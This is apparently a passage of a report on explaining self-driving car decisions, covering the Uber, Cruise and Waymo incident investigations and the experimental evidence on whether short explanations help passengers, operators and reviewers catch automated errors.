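The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It assigned vehicles and bicycles in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's previous positions, so it could no longer detect that the woman was moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record new positions, the goal was still wrong, because she was walking across the lane.

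At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software was designed to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, and it did so. After that second, it still could not avoid the collision within Uber's limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

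The car had been slowing slightly for more than a second, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. Someone with only the speed record might reasonably have concluded that the car was braking for the pedestrian.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the braking rules mattered. Uber capped the car's deceleration at 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could increase at 5 m/s³. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before the crash within those limits, the car would have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly.

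### From the braking rule to the company

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when nothing was there. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action might be technically reasonable, since a system under development will make errors. But the delay meant that Uber needed other safeguards, and it had weakened several of them.

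Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber's engineers disabled it whenever their software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

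In autumn 2017, Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The remaining operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, yet the software did not alert her when the one-second delay began. She had the power to stop the car, but the company had done little to make sure she knew when to use it.

She was also not watching the road. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction at that time. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing on her phone throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber could have checked such recordings but rarely did.

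The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had reason to expect such a crossing, because its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

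The investigation explains much less about why the software mislabelled the woman. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the error to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that didn't account for jaywalkers. Elsewhere, it says that the software could identify pedestrians but was not designed to treat them as intending to cross where there was no crosswalk. This limitation helps explain the bad prediction, but not why the software labelled a woman with a bicycle a "vehicle". On that question, the NTSB says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

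Uber also helped to investigate its own software. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that examined it: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from Volvo. Uber supplied a summary of the data and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of the sensor information. The investigators checked the car's recorded motion against Volvo's separate recorders, and the two agreed. Those recorders did not store the labels, so the investigators could not check the labels in the same way.

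### San Francisco: a frontal collision classified as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who had entered a San Francisco crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet.

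In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators. An appendix contains a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which traced the dragging through several stages:

1. The car tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its planner checked only whether either would enter the car's own path, not what might happen if they hit each other.
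2. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. The software ordered braking and steering 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.
3. To work out which side of the car had been hit, the collision software used its latest estimate of where nearby objects were. The lidar sensors it relied on could see only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.
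4. It treated a side impact as less serious than a frontal one. It therefore chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
5. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled. The software didn't recognise that it was in an acceptable place to stop, so the car set off again.
6. The car reached 7.7 mph. It stopped because one rear wheel was no longer turning in step with the others, which put the driving system into a degraded state.

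The software also had trouble labelling the pedestrian just before the collision, as in Tempe. Exponent found that this did not contribute to the dragging, because the car's rules treated everything except vehicles as a possible pedestrian after a collision. The important mistake was about her position, so training the car to recognise people more reliably would not by itself have corrected the response.

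Exponent calls the car's false detection of a side impact the root cause of its movement after the collision, and the map error a contributing factor. But correcting either error would apparently have kept the car still. If the car had classified the impact as frontal, it would have made an emergency stop, and a correct map would have shown that it had no need to move. The Shapley measure described earlier would therefore assign each error half the responsibility. The label "root cause" reflects a judgment about which error was more fundamental.

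Exponent also compared the car with a human driver and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have been unable to avoid hitting the pedestrian, which helps to excuse the collision. But the comparison counts strongly against the dragging, because an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

Exponent found no reported hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. This makes the explanation more troubling, because the car reached a dangerous action by following its rules from a mistaken assessment of the situation. Large sections of the published report, including much of the detail on collision detection, are blacked out to protect Cruise's business information. The published report also doesn't explain how the error got into the map. Exponent was independent of Cruise, but it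 worked from Cruise's documents and recorded data, viewed the data with Cruise's software, and relied on Cruise's engineers to explain the system.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Within hours of the crash, Cruise employees had worked out the most important fact, that the car had dragged the pedestrian. At 3:45 the next morning, the company's director of systems integrity told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian underneath, which he had inferred from data sent to Cruise's remote assistance centre. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day.

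Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors to find out why Cruise had not properly informed regulators. Cruise's representatives had planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". The video had no sound and showed nine camera views at once, with the dragging visible in one of them. Poor internet connections interrupted it in several meetings, and Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging in their first briefings with state and federal regulators.

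One Cruise vice-president who helped show the video to the San Francisco mayor's office did not know about the dragging and did not notice it while watching. A genuine recording is not always enough to explain an event. Viewers may need someone to tell them where to look, especially if they see the video only once.

Cruise's first report to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and its ten-day update also left out the dragging, even though the instructions were to include details of what happened after the crash. The paralegal who prepared the first report did not know about the dragging. Cruise included it only in its 30-day report. Meanwhile, its communications staff told reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", and kept saying so after senior managers had learned that it had moved again.

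California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and General Motors, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. The firm did not interview the regulators and could not determine conclusively which video the department had seen.

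### Austin: a wrong answer from a remote worker

Remote assistance can also cause a car's mistake. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

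The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how an automated car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, but nobody was hurt.

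The exchange gives a simple explanation of why the car moved, but in its account the NTSB does not explain the agent's answer. It does not state what images the agent saw, how clear they were, how long the agent had to examine them, or what the car's own software had concluded about the lights and stop arms. The answer is also ambiguous because the question covered two things, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

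A justification for driving on would have to show that the agent was in a position to know the answer, and that the car was right to rely on it. Suppose that the car's sensors had put the probability of active signals at 90%, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active would be

$$\frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.18,$$

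which corresponds to a probability of about 16%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a car should not simply replace its own evidence with a person's answer. If the agent wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits for nothing. A wrong "No" could put a child in danger, so Waymo would have good reason to require a second check before letting the car go.

The NTSB can ask the agent and Waymo about this, and its investigation may find good answers. A bystander would have seen only that the car stopped and then broke the law. They could plausibly have assumed that its cameras had failed to detect the stop arms, and missed the agent's part in the decision.

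### A software fix that may not have worked

Waymo's problems with school buses had started earlier. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus, then driven around the front of it near children who were getting off. NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, given how many miles Waymo's cars were driving. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update that it had already installed.

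The Austin incident happened after that update. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the known violations took place after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

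These numbers are a reason to doubt that Waymo had found every important cause. If some violations resulted from wrong answers by remote agents, for example, an update that only improved how the car detected stop arms would not have prevented them. The update may still have had an effect that doesn't show in the numbers, since Waymo's cars may have met more buses afterwards and schools may have been looking more carefully for violations. A repair is a useful test of an explanation. If engineers correct the supposed cause and the same failure continues, either the correction didn't work or they missed another cause.

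### Santa Monica: comparison with a modelled driver

Eleven days after the Austin incident, another empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old pupil near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from a school security camera and the car. The child got out of the last car in a queue of five and ran into the road between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, but its front right hit her. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

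The NTSB's preliminary facts do not include when the car detected the child or how fast it was going when it hit her. Waymo said in a public statement that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A collision at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

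If Waymo's figures are right, they are a good defence of the car's braking. The comparison justifies the outcome by showing that an attentive person would probably have done worse, but it does not explain the car's decisions. Waymo could have made the comparison without knowing why the software acted as it did. Outsiders would also need the same figures to check the result.

The most important decision may have come before the child appeared. The car was passing a queue of vehicles outside a school at about 8:30 in the morning, when children were arriving. The speed limit was 25 mph at the crash site, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The NTSB's account does not state how fast the car was going in that zone, or whether its planner had allowed for a child hidden between the queued vehicles.

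A lower speed could have made a large difference. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph, but less than 4 metres from 10 mph. Comparing the Waymo with a modelled driver who starts at the same speed tests its reaction, but not its choice of speed. To justify that choice, Waymo would have to show why 17 mph was appropriate there, or that a careful driver would have chosen a similar speed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

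### What outsiders could see

| Case | Available without the company's data | What the company's data added |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The damage, the car's recorded speed and the operator's streaming records | The changing labels, the discarded positions and the suppressed braking |
| San Francisco | The car's final position and physical traces on the road | The false side impact and the map error |
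| Austin | Bus camera footage of the car stopping and then driving on | The question to the remote agent and the answer |
| Santa Monica | School camera footage of the child and the collision | Waymo's figures for the detection and impact speed |

In each case, evidence from outside the company could establish much of what the vehicle did, but very little about why. Nobody could have discovered the one-second delay or the false side impact by watching the cars. Outsiders could still start an investigation or challenge a false account, as when a news report prompted NHTSA's inquiry into school buses and the streaming records contradicted the Uber operator.

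People produced all of these explanations afterwards, without a reliable explanation from the car itself. In Tempe and San Francisco, investigators could reconstruct the decisions because the software had stored its intermediate conclusions under names that people understood, such as "bicycle" and "side impact". An end-to-end network might have left no such labels, and investigators would then have needed to run experiments on the network to find out why the car didn't stop.

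## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A passenger or drone operator usually gets a one-sentence explanation and a few seconds to take it in, whereas the investigators in Tempe had 20 months, the car's recorded data and engineers to interpret it. Researchers who test whether such short explanations help can measure four outcomes, but they often treat an improvement in one as an improvement in all four.

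| Outcome | How to measure it | For the car that brakes for a shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask the person to predict what the system will do | She expects it to brake for other dark shapes in low sun. |
| Trust | Ask how much she trusts it | She feels calmer after hearing "pedestrian ahead". |
| Well-placed reliance | Compare how often she accepts right and wrong decisions | She accepts braking for people and objects to braking for shadows. |
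| Performance | Record crashes, takeover times or correct answers | She takes over in time to avoid a collision from behind. |

These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Suppose software tells a drone operator that 100 landing spots are clear, but people are standing on 20 of them. Without explanations, she approves 70 of the clear spots and 12 of the occupied ones, so 78 of her 100 decisions are correct. With explanations, she approves 78 clear spots and 18 occupied ones, so 80 are correct. The explanations have raised both her trust and her accuracy, but they have made her worse at catching the software's mistakes, since she now sends the drone towards a person 18 times instead of 12.

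Questionnaires are also a rough guide to what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they would rely on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so their stated reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Giving people a choice is more informative. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), for example, participants decided before each delivery whether to let a robot carry medicine by itself or to steer it remotely.

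### "How" and "why" messages in a simulator

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), an early experiment on cars, tested short spoken messages on 64 students driving a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students steered, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as a jaywalker. One group heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard no message.

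Drivers who heard the reason rated the car more highly on a scale that combined adjectives such as "helpful" and "reliable", averaging 24.3 compared with 21.4. The gap was about 0.57 times the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, a standardised difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The messages also seemed to affect driving. Students who heard only that the car was braking strayed over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering.

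However, this was the only one of six driving measures that differed significantly. The others were collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic-light violations and driving time. The published test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.011, which would not be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. Among drivers who weren't told that the car was braking, giving the reason made no difference.

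Koo and colleagues also concluded that hearing both messages made drivers anxious. They say higher scores on their scale mean better feelings, but the group they call least positive averaged 15.57 and the group they call most positive averaged 11.75. Either the description of the scale or the conclusion must be wrong, so this experiment is poor evidence that longer explanations upset drivers.

### When the car gives the wrong reason

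All the messages in that experiment were true. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of false explanations. They showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person watched nine scenarios, each in three versions that differed only in the car's explanation. For example, if the car was braking for a pedestrian, it said so in the correct version. In the second version, it said it was braking for a cyclist. In the third, it said it was merging right because of a cyclist.

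| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The drop in confidence may have been sensible, though it surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving was equally good in every version. If a car's explanations come from the list of objects its planner uses, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is evidence of a perception error that could matter next time, but if a separate program writes the explanations afterwards, the same mistake is little evidence about the driving. Viewers of the videos couldn't tell which kind of explanation they were hearing.

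The same reaction could also lead people to trust a car that drives badly. Participants rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important than the car's driving ability in their decision to rely on it (about 3.9 and 3.5 out of 5). The experiment may have encouraged this by varying only the explanations. But if real passengers also judge driving by the explanations, a manufacturer could win their confidence with fluent rationalisations even if the car drove badly. The experiment can't show whether passengers would notice bad driving, because the researchers removed the three scenarios in which the car had driven imperfectly.

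Explanations that reveal a car's errors can also worry passengers. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Some drives had vague spoken explanations that hid the car's perception errors, and others had specific ones that revealed them. Passengers felt more anxious and less safe when the specific explanations revealed many errors than when they revealed few. Explanations that revealed many errors also gave passengers a stronger urge to take over than vague explanations did, although the simulator did not let them.

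Many of a self-driving car's perception errors are harmless, such as mistaking a van for a bus, and a passenger who can do nothing about them may reasonably prefer not to hear about them. A remote operator needs to know about them because she can intervene. But a company that gives passengers only vague explanations would also hide the errors that should worry them.

### Purposes and mechanisms

A true explanation can still be unsatisfying. An autonomous car's stop can be explained by a mechanism ("because two people stepped onto the crossing") or by a purpose ("to let two people cross"). *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines which kind people use and prefer.

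In the first of two studies, 54 people watched overhead animations of traffic and explained what a blue car did. They answered separate questions about the car's purpose, what had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. In the second study, 382 other people rated 986 of these explanations.

People rated answers to the purpose and mechanism questions about equally, and slightly above the counterfactual answers. The best predictor of a high rating was how much the rater thought an explanation referred to the car's goals or intentions, whichever question it answered. It made no difference whether the explanations' writers had been told that the car drove itself. Most explanations (73%) mixed at least two types, so designers don't have to choose between purposes and mechanisms.

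Gyevnar and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which people preferred counterfactuals, for example when software explained its judgment of whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. That software applied one simple rule, so "three drinks would have been under the limit" told users most of what they needed to know. The choice of counterfactual may matter too. "If nobody had been crossing, the car would not have stopped" leaves out the purpose of stopping, while "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit someone" conveys it. The result therefore doesn't count against planners that justify an action by describing how the alternative would have been worse.

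These ratings measure what people like to hear. The people who wrote the explanations worked only from an animation, not from a record of a planner's decision. Raters also judged whether each explanation helped them decide when to trust the car, and the three types barely differed on that question.

### Checking a drone's security alerts

The experiments on passengers contain few wrong decisions for anyone to catch. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) deliberately included some in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. Their software examines data from drones and their ground stations for signs of a cyberattack. They asked 57 people with some experience of AI to check 20 of its verdicts, 14 right and six wrong.

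One group saw only the verdicts. A second had a dashboard that showed which data had contributed to each verdict and what would have changed it. A third could question a chatbot that drew on the same information. Participants made one decision before using these tools and another afterwards. The researchers included wrong verdicts with high confidence scores and correct verdicts with low ones, so that nobody could succeed just by following the score.

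| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Correct first judgements kept when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The explanations improved accuracy considerably, with dashboard users scoring about one standard deviation higher than people who received no explanation. But somebody who accepted every verdict without looking would have scored 70%, and the chatbot's users did hardly better than that.

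If each final decision was simply to accept or reject a verdict, the averages suggest that the improvement came from people accepting more correct verdicts, and that the explanations didn't help them reject wrong ones. People without explanations accepted about 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. Dashboard users accepted 13.0 correct verdicts and 4.2 wrong ones, and chatbot users accepted 13.0 and 4.8.

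The figures for abandoned judgements are less precise, because each person had at most six chances to be right when the software was wrong, but the drop from 57% to 11% is large. Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's fluent answers made people less likely to check the underlying data, and they suggest interfaces that require users to examine the evidence before accepting a verdict.

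In a second recent experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations to an AI system's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But as in the first experiment, people got no better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

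### What the combined studies show

Three analyses combine the results of many experiments, mostly outside driving and robotics. Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This would mean that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation doesn't measure whether the systems deserved that trust.

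*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) looked at accuracy instead, in tasks where people choose between fixed options. People who received AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who received the advice alone. If you picked one person at random from the group with explanations and one from the advice-only group, the one with explanations would do better about 52.5% of the time.

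Even that small advantage may be an overestimate. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, it was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. No type of explanation did significantly better than the others.

The third analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. When people received explanations but never learned whether their answers were right, the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.31 standard deviations.

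This doesn't contradict Haag's result, because it makes a different comparison. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, a person using its advice is right 84% of the time, and a person who also sees explanations is right 85% of the time. The explanations help slightly, but leaving the decision to the AI would be better.

Berger and colleagues found a more hopeful pattern in studies that gave people feedback on the right answers as they went along. When people received both explanations and feedback, the person and system together tended to do better than either alone, by 0.30 (uncertainty range −0.18 to 0.48). This makes sense, because people can learn which explanations accompany mistakes only if they find out which decisions were mistakes. But only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and none varied it within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain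 the pattern.

### Task, timing and expertise

The people in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment lost confidence when they received a wrong explanation, whereas the people checking drone alerts often accepted wrong verdicts. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Anyone watching the video could see that the "cyclist" was a pedestrian. Finding a mistake in a drone alert requires interpreting network traffic and flight data, and accepting a coherent summary is much easier.

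A passenger who is reading her phone when the car brakes hasn't seen the road, so she is in the same position as the drone checkers. A remote assistant who gets a message without the camera image is too, and the image might help her more than a better-worded message would. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and the people who checked the evidence may have already doubted the AI.

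The effect of an explanation's timing depends on the task. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan says in DBusiness' *Report Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* that a car's explanations build trust only if they come before it acts. Once the car has braked, its passenger has no decision left to make. Someone auditing alerts after an incident still has decisions to make, and in that task the later explanations strongly affected what people accepted.

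When drivers need to take over control, knowing how uncertain the car is may help them more than knowing the reasons for its decisions, because they can respond to a sign of uncertainty faster than they can evaluate an argument. Omeiza and colleagues cite earlier research in which a display of the car's uncertainty at the edge of the driver's view reduced drivers' workload and improved their takeovers.

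Evidence on expertise is mixed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper about tutoring, cites a finding that non-experts are more prone to over-reliance because they are less able to judge whether an answer is correct. Yet the people checking drone alerts all knew something about AI, and many still gave up correct judgements. Among Kaufman and colleagues' participants, those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about autonomous vehicles tended to be more comfortable relying on them (a correlation of 0.38). Knowing what an attack on a drone looks like seems more likely to protect against a wrong verdict than knowing how AI works.

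None of these four driving experiments put anyone in a real vehicle. Koo and colleagues used a stationary simulator, Omeiza and colleagues virtual reality, Kaufman and colleagues online videos, and Gyevnar and colleagues animations seen from above. The drone experiment used recorded data. People in these settings face no danger and know they are supposed to pay attention. In a real vehicle, a false explanation might frighten passengers more, or they might stop listening to explanations after the first week.

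### Can people judge a decision by its reasons?

A justification should help someone tell a right decision from a wrong one. Testing this requires both right and wrong decisions, the system's actual reasons for them, and a comparison group that sees the same decisions without the reasons. Kaufman and colleagues used only good driving, and the explanations in Gyevnar and colleagues' study came from onlookers. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), participants judged whether a car's explanations of five scenes were correct. Because a car can accurately describe an illegal turn, this tests whether the explanations fit the scenes but not whether they help people judge the decisions.

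In some experiments, "justification" means something weaker. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, the robot gave a "justification message" after each failed delivery, which could be an explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The earlier experiments in which robots cited the norms they had upheld come closer to testing justification, but they measured how much people disapproved, and a robot that cited an admirable norm after a bad decision might reduce disapproval just as much.

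The drone experiment meets all three conditions, and its result is partly encouraging. People without explanations could barely tell the software's correct classifications from its wrong ones, while those who used the dashboard accepted more of the correct ones and no more of the wrong ones. But participants only had to judge a factual question, whether the software had classified the data correctly. They didn't have to decide whether a drone was right to abandon its delivery because of a suspected attack.

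A similar experiment on driving could cover both questions. To test the factual one, participants would watch a car brake for real pedestrians and for shadows, with and without its stated reason, and with and without the camera image. "I braked for a pedestrian" sounds equally plausible in both cases, so the reason alone should not help participants tell them apart, but the reason and the image together might. To test the question about norms, the car would cross a solid line, sometimes to pass a broken-down van and sometimes to save five seconds. If its reasons work as justifications, people who hear them should become more willing to accept crossing to pass the van and less willing to accept crossing to save time.
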